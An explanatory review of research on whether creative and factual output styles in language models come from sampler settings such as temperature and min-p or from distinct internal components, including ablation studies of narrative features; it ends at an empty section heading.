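# Creative and factual modes in language models: do different output styles use different internal circuits?

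## What a mode, an entropy level and a circuit are

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. A separate routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. By repeating this loop the same model can write a bedtime story, explain a tax rule or list the capitals of Africa. A behavioural mode is a recognisable way of producing text, such as storytelling or factual answering. (Statisticians use "mode" for the most probable value of a distribution, which is a different idea.)

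In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built 450 pairs of prompts that differ only in the requested genre, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". When one model runs both prompts, its weights, the numbers set by training, are the same each time, but the first prompt tends to produce characters and events and the second tends to produce general statements. What differs inside the network between the two runs?

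The everyday contrast between "creative" and "factual" output gives little help in answering, because it runs together three properties of a text:

- **Entropy** is a matter of how many next tokens are live at a given point.
- **Genre** is the kind of text: a story, an explanation, a poem, a software licence.
- **Truth** is whether the model recalled the content or made it up.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows how easily they are confused with one another. It argues that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" in these models, based on the effects of a sampling setting that controls entropy. Low values give accurate but repetitive text, and higher values give more varied but less reliable text. This may describe many outputs well enough, but a researcher who finds some part of the network more active for the story prompt still has to work out which of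 the three properties that part's activity depends on.

### From text to token

Nearly all of the work on this question concerns transformers, the architecture of GPT-3 and of the models that came after it. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the later steps that most interpretability research now uses. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes one layer's update in simplified form as

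new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. A head moves information from one token position to another, and it separately computes where to take information from and what to carry over. In the teacher example, a head could carry information about the word "story" forward to the position where the answer begins. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream at that position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Liu and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

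After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split a token's logit into the amounts that each head and each MLP contributed, and so ask which components favoured "Once" over "Teachers" as the opening word. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes this technique, logit attribution. Real models also rescale the stream before this multiplication, which complicates the split.

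A forward pass is the network's whole computation from text to logits. Outside the network, a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws a token.

### Entropy and temperature

Write zᵢ for the logit of token i, and T for the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. The sampler divides every logit by T before applying softmax, so the probability of token i is

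pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and the entropy of the resulting distribution is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Some authors use base 2 and report bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats. An entropy near zero means that one token has almost all the probability. The maximum for n tokens is ln n, when all n are equally likely.

Suppose that a vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1.

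| Temperature | Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy (nats) | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

The maximum entropy here is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The last column gives the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average entropy over the length of a generated text and exponentiate the average. They call the result the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps.

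The network produced the same four logits in every row. Temperature also doesn't change the order of the tokens. The most likely token at 0.5 is still the most likely at 2, but by a smaller margin. Samplers often remove unlikely tokens too, for instance by keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. An entropy figure can therefore describe either the model's own distribution, at temperature 1 with no tokens removed, or that distribution after the sampler has changed it.

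Entropy is easy to confuse with surprise. The surprise of a token is the negative log of the probability the model gave it before it appeared. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that in a long text sampled from a model, average surprise converges on average entropy. The proof doesn't cover text from other sources. When they ran a *Harper's Magazine* article through Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprise was several standard deviations above the average entropy. Many comparisons of genres score human writing by its surprise, so their results may not apply to what a model does when it writes in those genres itself.

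### Base models and post-training

A base model has been trained only to predict text, mostly written by people. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), train it towards the answers that raters prefer (preference training), and reward it for outputs that score well (reinforcement learning). Yang and colleagues call the result an aligned model, and other papers use the terms instruct model or instruction-tuned model.

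A base model has no built-in way to recognize a user's turn, so it may continue the text of a request instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues used base models, so they had to put the label "Instruction" before each teacher prompt and "Response" after it. Even then, some outputs continued past the answer into a new, invented instruction. Several developers publish a model's weights from both before and after post-training, which lets researchers study how post-training changes entropy while the architecture stays the same.

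### Entropy, genre and truth come apart

A model's next-token entropy can be close to zero on a well-known piece of fiction. Mudireddy and colleagues fed an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its next-token distribution at each step. The average entropy was 0.11 bits, or about 0.08 nats, which amounts to 1.08 live tokens per step. The passage is highly imaginative, but the model had only one likely continuation at nearly every step. They conclude that the model had memorised it. A famous poem that a model has memorised would presumably look the same. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that the natural-language text that models reproduce word for word is largely liturgy, software licences and web-page boilerplate. These genres have little in common except that the training data contained many copies of such texts.

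The *Alice* passage is also hard to classify by the third property. Its events never happened, but a model that recites it is recalling text rather than inventing it. "Truth" can mean accuracy about the world or faithfulness to a source, and the second meaning is often more useful for studying a model's internals.

Choosing a random number, by contrast, calls for high entropy but no creativity. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open-weight models for a random integer in a given range and computed the probability of every possible answer without sampling. For the range from 1 to 30, the entropy of the base version of OLMo-2-7B was only 0.029 nats below the maximum of 3.401 nats.

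That holds for base models and often fails after post-training. Ansari found that the instruction-tuned gemma-3-4b-it put a probability of about 1.000 on the number 17 when its reply had to begin with "Answer:", for an entropy of roughly 0.003 nats. Its base version was within 0.051 nats of the maximum. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 200 calls per question. The model gave 42 in 78% of requests for a uniform random integer up to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. Base models are not perfectly random either. West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models already chose 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin than aligned models did. Entropy therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

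More entropy does not always make a text more creative. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) includes samples with very high entropy. One with an entropy of 5.0 wanders from fruit drinks to a maple syrup recipe to lemons in a garden, and one at 7.6 is a jumble of punctuation, web code and word fragments.

Genre and entropy are somewhat related. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates the temperature at which a text would be most typical of a model's output, and gets about 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for code. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and it comes from English text and small to medium-sized models. Variation within creative writing seems at least as important. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates entropy from the probabilities a model assigns to existing texts, and finds that it is low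 for children's stories, intermediate for fiction and highest for modern poetry. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) finds that fiction by every model it tests has lower entropy than human fiction, and that the gap is wider for instruct models than for their base versions. A chatbot's story may therefore be fairly predictable even though its genre is imaginative.

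Entropy is an unreliable guide to truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* distinguishes two sources of a flat distribution. The model may have no stored answer, as with an obscure date of birth, or the context may allow many good continuations, as at the start of a story. The entropy can be the same in both cases. A sharp distribution can also produce a false statement. *HACK* (2025) studies hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported, on questions for which tests had shown that the model held the right answer. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty, while many correct answers came with low certainty. An earlier paper on the same phenomenon, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), put the confident share at about 20% for a Mistral model in one setting. Correct answers were more certain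 on the whole, so entropy carries some information about truth, but a component that lowers entropy is not necessarily a component for facts.

Genre and truth are independent almost by definition, since a story can be true, as in a memoir, and an explanation can be wrong. They also seem only loosely linked inside the network, since Liu and colleagues got mixed results on hallucination tests when they disabled components associated with narrative.

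### Features, circuits and kinds of evidence

To say that two modes use different machinery, we need a way to divide that machinery into parts. Attention heads and neurons are poor units for this, though they are the obvious ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons and single attention heads each respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, set out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

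Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first one from a long list of directions while using only a few of them at a time. For an activation vector x it computes an approximation

x̂ = b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

where b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a learned direction, and each aⱼ says how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes most of the aⱼ to zero. The SAEs that Liu and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small have about 32,000 directions for a stream of 768 numbers, with 32 of them active at once. An SAE feature is one such direction. Researchers interpret it by collecting the texts on which it is most active, or by having a language model do so and write a short description. Known examples include features for Arabic text and for the Golden Gate Bridge.

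Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. In two large evaluations, SAEs did no better than simple methods at detecting a concept the researcher had named beforehand, and plain prompting beat them at making a model bring that concept up. Working with named concepts and discovering new ones both matter here, because "narrative" is a concept that a researcher brings to the network, and the network may be organized along other lines.

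A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. A list of features that are active during stories is not yet a circuit, because it leaves out the connections. Evidence that a component belongs to a circuit varies in strength.

The weakest kind is correlation. A researcher records activations while the model processes stories and explanations, and looks for components that differ between them. A more systematic method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "story", from the activations. In the teacher example, a probe would almost certainly succeed, because only one of the prompts contains the word "story". Its success would prove that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that anything later in the network uses it. For that reason, Sharkey and colleagues class what probes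 find as correlations rather than causal variables.

Steering provides more evidence because it is an intervention. The researcher adds a direction, called the steering vector, to the residual stream while the model generates text, or increases the value of an SAE feature, and checks whether the output moves towards the behaviour. If the explanation prompt now produces a story, the direction can cause storytelling. This doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when someone simply asks for a story, because a strong enough intervention may work through a mechanism that the model never uses in ordinary runs.

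Ablation tests more directly whether a model relies on a component, by removing the component's contribution and observing what the model then fails to do. Liu and colleagues set the output of a head or neuron to zero. For an SAE feature, they subtracted only its share, aⱼdⱼ, from the residual stream. Ablation also needs a random control, in which the researcher removes an equal number of components picked at random, because damage of any kind makes text worse. Removing random SAE features from Gemma-2-2B raised the share of broken outputs, mostly loops and near-empty answers, from 2.1% to 6.7%. Without the control, a researcher could mistake general damage for the loss of a storytelling mechanism. Liu and colleagues used ten random sets for each ablation.

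Ablation results often contradict the correlations that prompted them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that heads with neat, interpretable patterns are often dispensable, while some critical heads do nothing a person can recognise. Networks are also redundant, so removing a component that matters may have no visible effect because other components compensate. Even a clean ablation doesn't prove that two behaviours have distinct circuits, which takes further tests. All of this requires access to a model's weights. The models in Liu and colleagues' study have 124 million to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and how well findings at that size carry over to the largest systems is largely untested.

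### Three readings of the evidence

The published results can be read in three ways. Researchers have not formed organised schools on this question, and one person may favour different readings for different modes.

Under the sampler interpretation, the network performs the same kind of computation in every case and outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The so-called creative and factual modes come mainly from how the sampler draws from that distribution, through temperature and truncation.

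On the components reading, some heads, neurons or features are used mainly for a particular style. A request for a story activates parts of the network that are largely inactive when the request is for an explanation, so removing those parts should harm stories more than explanations.

Under the steering interpretation, one shared network produces all the styles. The prompt, post-training or an added vector shifts the network's internal state, so the same components compute different things.

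## The view that modes come from the sampler, not the network

The argument for the sampler view is that the forward pass finishes before the sampler applies a temperature or discards any tokens, so temperature is not an input to it. If a developer runs the prompt "Write a story about a teacher" at temperature 0.2 and again at 1.5, every attention head, neuron and SAE feature takes the same values in both runs until the first token is sampled, apart from hardware rounding noise.

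The sampler setting also has no effect on the network's activations at any later token, provided that the text up to that point is the same. A researcher who compared activations at one such token under a "creative" and a "factual" setting would find no difference, and therefore no circuit specific to either setting and no component to ablate.

Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, built their measurements on this separation. For each token that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated, they computed two distributions from one set of logits: the raw one, and the one that the sampler used after applying the temperature. The two differ only in the odds between tokens, which for any pair i and j are

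pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T)

If two tokens' logits differ by 2, the odds favoring the higher one are about 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5, 7.4 to 1 at temperature 1 and 2.7 to 1 at temperature 2. The less likely token's probability never reaches zero at any positive temperature. Without truncation, a model can therefore write any text at temperature 0.5 that it can write at temperature 2, though perhaps so rarely that nobody would ever see it.

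### What top-p and min-p remove

Temperature never removes a token, so removing tokens takes a separate step. The simplest method, top-k, keeps the k most likely tokens and drops the others. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps a share of the probability instead of a fixed number of tokens. The sampler adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most likely, until the total reaches p. It then discards the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of those it kept so that they sum to 1.

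Suppose p is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The running total is 0.881 after two tokens and 0.968 after three, so the sampler keeps the first three and drops the fourth. After rescaling, the three remaining tokens have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Min-p sampling multiplies the highest token probability by a fraction and discards every token whose probability is below the result. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off in this example is 0.064, which also removes only the fourth token. The cut-off is higher when the model is more certain of its top token. It is 0.09 when that token has a probability of 0.90, but only 0.005 when the probability is 0.05.

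Top-p and min-p can differ a great deal when the distribution has a long tail, as it does at high temperature. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.10, 19 other sensible tokens share 0.50 equally, and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.40 equally. The sensible tokens add up to only 0.60, so top-p at 0.9 must also keep 7,500 senseless tokens. Min-p at 0.1 removes every token with less than a tenth of the leading token's probability, here 0.01, so it removes all 10,000. This is the main reason to expect min-p to allow higher temperatures without the text becoming nonsense.

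The order of temperature and truncation also matters. If truncation comes first, the same tokens survive at every temperature, and temperature only changes the odds among them. If temperature comes first, a higher value lets more tokens through. Two programs with identical settings can therefore produce different text from the same logits, without any difference in the network.

### Temperature as a creativity control

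If the creative mode were a sampler setting, raising the temperature should make a model's writing more creative, and many people describe temperature this way. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, using the 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 70B. They generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0, with the prompt "Write a story." and top-k at 50. They compared these with the greedy story, which the model writes when the sampler always takes the most likely token. Stories from high temperatures were not much further from the greedy story in meaning than stories from low temperatures, and the ranges overlapped heavily.

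Thirty-six people then rated stories from a pool of 31 on five-point scales. Novelty rose by 0.31 points per unit of temperature, or about 0.6 points over the whole range. Stories also became harder to follow, by 0.24 points per unit. Temperature had no significant effect on typicality (whether the text was recognisably a story) or cohesion (whether its sentences and characters fitted together). The study used a single prompt, and agreement among the raters was a little below the usual standard. The top-k limit probably reduced both effects, since it excluded the least likely tokens at every temperature.

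An experiment from the same year separated variety from creativity more clearly. In an appendix to *LLM Discussion*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the alternative-uses test, which asks for creative uses of an everyday object such as a fork, at temperatures from 0 to 2. As the temperature rose, the answers shared less wording, but their scores for originality and elaboration barely changed and sometimes fell. From 1.6 upwards, the output included unrecognisable symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo both generated and scored the answers, so the flat scores could partly reflect a weak judge.

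Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, could measure originality more directly because they used OLMo-7B, a base model whose training data is public. They counted the share of short word sequences in each output that never occurred in that data, and had GPT-4o rate the output's quality. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

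Novelty here is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, so it is low whenever either is low. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18. The researchers raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 on story endings, lines of poetry and problems that require improvising with tools. Originality rose throughout, but quality fell, so novelty rose and then declined. (The paper calls this curve "U-shaped", but it is an inverted U.) The best temperature varied by task.

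Post-training, which changes the weights, improved both measures in the poetry task. At temperature 1.0, quality rose from 0.39 for the base OLMo-7B to 0.62 for the post-trained version, and originality for five-word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Changing the temperature raised one measure but lowered the other. The comparison of base and post-trained models covers only one pair, and post-training helped most on poetry.

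The more recent results mostly agree with these. Parupudi and colleagues generated answers to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, with no truncation, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank the three answers to each prompt. GPT-4o ranked 0.8 first, alone or tied, on 293 prompts and 0.3 first on 217. It ranked 1.5 last on 499 prompts, and Gemini did so on all 500. Three of the paper's co-authors ranked 150 of the sets without knowing the temperatures and saw almost no difference between 0.3 and 0.8. All the judges had instructions to penalise incoherence, which counted against the highest setting. Still, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8, which is about what a user would try in practice, had little effect on how creative a single answer seemed.

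At temperature 1.5, the sampler drew a token from outside the 200 most likely ones in 88% of positions, so it was no longer choosing among good alternatives. Parupudi and colleagues estimate that about 13 percentage points of probability moved away from the tokens that had made up the top 90% of the raw distribution. The estimate uses only the recorded tokens, so it probably understates how much probability went to the tail.

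*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) measured variety across many answers, where temperature should help most. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and the number of distinct combinations from 89 to 97. At 2.0, the output was often too garbled to classify. Post-training may explain the small gain. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as Ansari found for some requests for a random number, a moderate increase in temperature rarely changes the answer.

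The effect on variety was clearer in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), in which LLaMA3-8B proposed molecules to meet a set constraint. Uniqueness and diversity rose steadily from temperature 0.25 to 1.5, while the share of successful molecules improved slightly until about 1.0 and then dropped. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and convergent creativity, which is roughly how well an answer fits the task.

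*CreativityNeuro* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which temperature did influence scores on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words that are as unrelated to one another as possible. This test may be unusually sensitive to temperature, because a list of unrelated words doesn't have to be coherent as a story does. The choice of model still seems to matter more than temperature. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gave the task to a range of models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and the models' rankings at different temperatures correlated at 0.80 to 0.93.

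Temperature controls variety, which helps, up to a point, when a user wants many answers to choose from. Its defect as a control for creativity is that the sampler applies the same value at every position. A higher temperature flattens the distribution over next words, which makes a story less predictable after "The teacher opened the", where many words would fit. But in a sentence about the capital of Ethiopia, only "Ababa" is correct after "Addis", so flattening the distribution there can only cause mistakes.

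### The dispute over min-p

Min-p was an attempt to get the variety without the mistakes. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and claimed that it produced better and more diverse text than existing samplers, especially in creative writing at high temperatures. Reviewers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper the 18th-highest score of all submissions. If the claim were right, it would considerably strengthen the sampler interpretation, because a change made entirely outside the network would have improved creative writing.

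In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed the evidence and rejected the claim. The original human study compared min-p, top-p and plain sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, but the original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It also pooled all conditions into a single test, including some that set top-p to 0.1, a very strict value that lowered top-p's scores.

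Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested each comparison separately, within the setting meant to give high diversity. The twelve comparisons covered two measures, three temperatures and two rival samplers. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level. After a correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant.

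Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores and running a second human study. The new study used a complete story instead of short paragraphs, allowed more reading time, used less extreme top-p values and applied temperature before truncation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p beat the other samplers only in conditions where it scored lower than it could at other settings. For example, at temperature 2 in the high-diversity condition, it beat the others but scored lower than it had at temperature 1. They also found that Nguyen and colleagues had reported one min-p average as 7.80 when the published data gave 5.80.

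The automatic evaluations of creative writing were no more decisive. A language model compared each sampler's output with plain sampling at temperature 1, and the main win rates were 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. Min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues tested an equal number of settings for each sampler and found no consistent advantage for min-p. The original authors objected to the prompt format. In a rerun with the corrected format, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models.

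The reanalysis doesn't prove that the samplers are equal. Five nominally significant results out of twelve is more than chance would usually produce, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures. They suggest that samplers perform about equally well after equal tuning, but say this needs more research. If they are right, truncation mostly limits the damage from a high temperature, and the quality of the writing depends on the distribution the network produces.

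### Style controls in products

In 2023 Microsoft let users of Bing Chat choose between "creative", "balanced" and "precise" styles. It described creative answers as more original and imaginative and precise answers as more factual and concise, which matches the popular idea of a temperature dial. But a company can produce such differences by changing the temperature, adding hidden instructions to the prompt, using a different model, or some combination of these. Hidden instructions and a different model would both change what happens inside the network, so the style menu is not evidence that modes come from the sampler.

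Some recent models no longer let users set the temperature. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each provider's default sampling because several of the APIs, which the paper doesn't name, rejected a temperature setting. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also has no temperature parameter. Providers may still set a temperature internally.

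These models still change style readily. In a small check by Jalal-Kamali, each of the six adopted a requested format on at least 18 of 20 prompts, and on at most 5 of 20 when the prompt didn't ask for it. Only the wording of the prompt changed. The two teacher prompts show the same effect for genre. The sampler applies the same rule to both, so the difference must come from the logits, which the network computes. The sampler can explain why two answers to the same prompt vary, but not why a request for a story produces a story.

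### Sampled tokens return to the network

The main objection to the argument from the order of operations is that it covers only one token at a time. Each sampled token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Two runs at different temperatures start with identical activations, but once they draw different tokens, the network is processing different texts. Over a few hundred tokens, temperature could push the network into a different state even though it is never an input to the network.

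Data from Parupudi and colleagues suggest that sampling at a high temperature can change the network's later predictions through the text it produces. At each position in a response, they counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the raw distribution, then looked at the positions where that number was lowest. One token was enough at temperatures 0.3 and 0.8, but it took at least ten at 1.5. Temperature reshapes the distribution only after the network outputs it, so for a given prompt, it could have widened the raw distribution only by changing the text. The paper instead attributes its results to the reshaping. The sampler had probably drawn a series of improbable tokens, leaving text with no obvious continuation.

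That difference is inside the network, but it may not be a "creative mode". The same activations would appear if the garbled text were pasted into a prompt and the model were run at temperature 0.3. Researchers who compare activations across temperatures therefore need to hold the text fixed, or they will mistake a response to unusual text for a mechanism tied to the temperature setting. This measure showed no difference between 0.3 and 0.8, where the output stays readable.

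*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) examines whether a model can infer its own temperature from what it has written. Comşa and Shanahan first asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, and it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. It appeared to judge correctly, which they counted as a minimal form of introspection.

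Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test with two GPT-4-family models and two Gemini models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was.

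In a second experiment, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences from temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above, and asked each model to judge its own sentences and those of the others. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models did no better on their own output than on another model's. The models seem to have relied on the common association between wild writing and high temperature, which was a poor guide here. Song and colleagues tested only what the models reported in words, so a short sentence may still carry some trace of the temperature that a probe could find in the activations.

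## The view that styles have their own components

If storytelling has its own components, removing them should harm stories more than explanations. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published the most direct test of this prediction so far.

### Scoring narrativity

Many texts are partly narrative. A court decision, for instance, usually recounts the events of the case before it turns to the law. Liu and colleagues therefore scored how narrative each text is instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. They took their criteria from narratology, the academic study of narrative. A rater scores each text from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. Agency is high when the text follows one or a few characters who act and experience things. Event sequencing is high when a reader could easily put "then" between the sentences. World building is high when a reader can picture a single coherent setting. The text's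 narrativity is the average of the three scores.

The texts came from NarraDetect, a collection of short passages in 18 genres that range from fairy tales and memoirs to legal contracts and scientific abstracts. Three trained annotators had rated 394 of them. Liu and colleagues had three open-weight language models rate another 13,530 and averaged their scores. On the human-rated passages, each model's overall ratings correlated with the annotators' average at 0.88 to 0.90. The researchers used the machine-rated passages to choose components and the human-rated ones to test them.

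### Finding the components and removing them

Liu and colleagues ran the passages through GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded each component's average activity over the tokens of each passage. They measured activity as the activation value for a neuron or SAE feature, and as the length of the output vector for an attention head. They then computed the rank correlation between each component's activity and the passages' narrativity, which is 1 if activity and narrativity rank the passages in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

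They kept every component with a correlation of at least 0.5. This selected 28 heads (2.7% of the total), 4,157 neurons (0.9%) and 1,211 features (0.1%) in Llama, but only two heads in GPT-2 Small and three in Gemma.

They then ablated each set and measured how much the model's loss rose on each human-rated passage. Loss here is the average surprise of the passage's tokens. The table gives the correlation between the rise in loss and the passage's narrativity.

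| Components removed | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Narrative neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Narrative heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Random features | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Removing the narrative features or neurons hurt the models' predictions more on passages that were more narrative, while removing random ones hurt predictions about equally on all passages. Removing the heads had a weak effect at best.

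Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the features. Removing a feature changes nothing at tokens where it is inactive, and they had selected features that are most active in narrative passages. Removing these features therefore disturbs narrative passages more, whatever the features respond to. A set of features for past-tense verbs and personal pronouns would probably produce a similar pattern. Comparison with random sets of features can't rule this out, because the activity of a random set doesn't follow any one property of the text. A stricter control would remove features that follow another property, such as formality, as closely as the selected features follow narrative.

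Judging by their labels, some of the "narrative" features may respond to the surface of stories rather than to characters or events. Liu and colleagues looked up each feature in Neuronpedia, a public database of short descriptions, written by a language model, of what features respond to. Some descriptions fit the theory well. A Llama feature for "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences" correlated more strongly with agency than with the other two dimensions. But a Gemma feature with one of the highest reported correlations, 0.86, is described as "punctuation and sentence endings", and Llama and GPT-2 Small have similar punctuation features, at 0.81 and 0.72. Stories probably have shorter sentences than contracts or scientific abstracts, so a feature that responds to full stops would be more active in them on average. However, the automatic descriptions are unreliable, and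 such a feature may also carry information about the sentence that has just ended.

### Stories without the narrative features

The loss measurements used text that people had already written. To see what the models write themselves, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama their pairs of story and explanation prompts. They left out GPT-2 Small because it couldn't produce coherent text often enough. Two language models that had not been used in the earlier labelling rated the results.

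Llama's ordinary stories averaged 4.05 for agency and its explanations 1.78. Across both kinds of prompt, removing the narrative features lowered agency by an average of 1.53 points, event sequencing by 1.20 and world building by 1.03. Removing random sets of equal size lowered these scores by at most 0.11. In Gemma, the three drops were 1.86, 1.40 and 1.27 points, compared with 0.36 to 0.44 for random sets. Removing narrative neurons had a smaller effect, and removing narrative heads had little more effect than removing random heads.

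These drops are nearly as large as the scale allows. Llama's average agency score over all prompts fell from about 2.9 to about 1.4, on a scale whose minimum is 1. So the ablated model's output was less narrative on average than the intact model's explanations, even though half the prompts asked for stories.

Damaged text also scores low on narrativity, which could inflate the effect. After the ablation, 14.1% of Llama's outputs were loops or nearly empty, compared with 8.1% before and about 7% with random features removed. Excluding these outputs changed each drop by at most 0.11 points, so obvious breakage doesn't explain the drops. However, the filter catches only very short or highly repetitive text.

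The clearest example is Llama's response to the prompt "Write a story concerning repairing a bicycle." The intact model wrote about a cyclist on the way to a shop who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Liu and colleagues then removed only the 416 features that followed agency more closely than the other dimensions. The model now wrote general advice, starting with the point that bicycle repair takes patience and then saying that the first step is to identify the problem. The text was still fluent and on the same topic, but it no longer had a cyclist or a story, and its agency score dropped from 5 to 1.

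Removing the event features instead produced text in which hardly anything happened. A boy named John had a flat tyre and wanted to ride his bicycle and go to the park. Removing the world-building features left an ordinary story about a flat tyre and a happy ride home.

Llama's responses to three other story prompts, which the researchers drew at random, are less clear-cut. Without the agency features, a story about competition for water became a short essay on water scarcity. The stories about metamorphosis and a river became repetitive definitions, such as a single repeated sentence about transformation. Removing agency features can therefore turn a story into an explanation, but it can also produce repetitive text with little content.

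The averages for all of Llama's story prompts show how far the three groups of features can be told apart:

| Features removed | Change in agency | Change in events | Change in world building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequencing (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World building (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features lowered the event scores more than removing the event features did. Removing the world-building features had little effect, and not specifically on world building. The pattern in Gemma was similar. Characters seem to matter most to these models' stories, which makes some sense, since events usually need somebody to happen to. But the results don't support the idea that a model has one set of components for each of the three dimensions.

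### Story comprehension and hallucination

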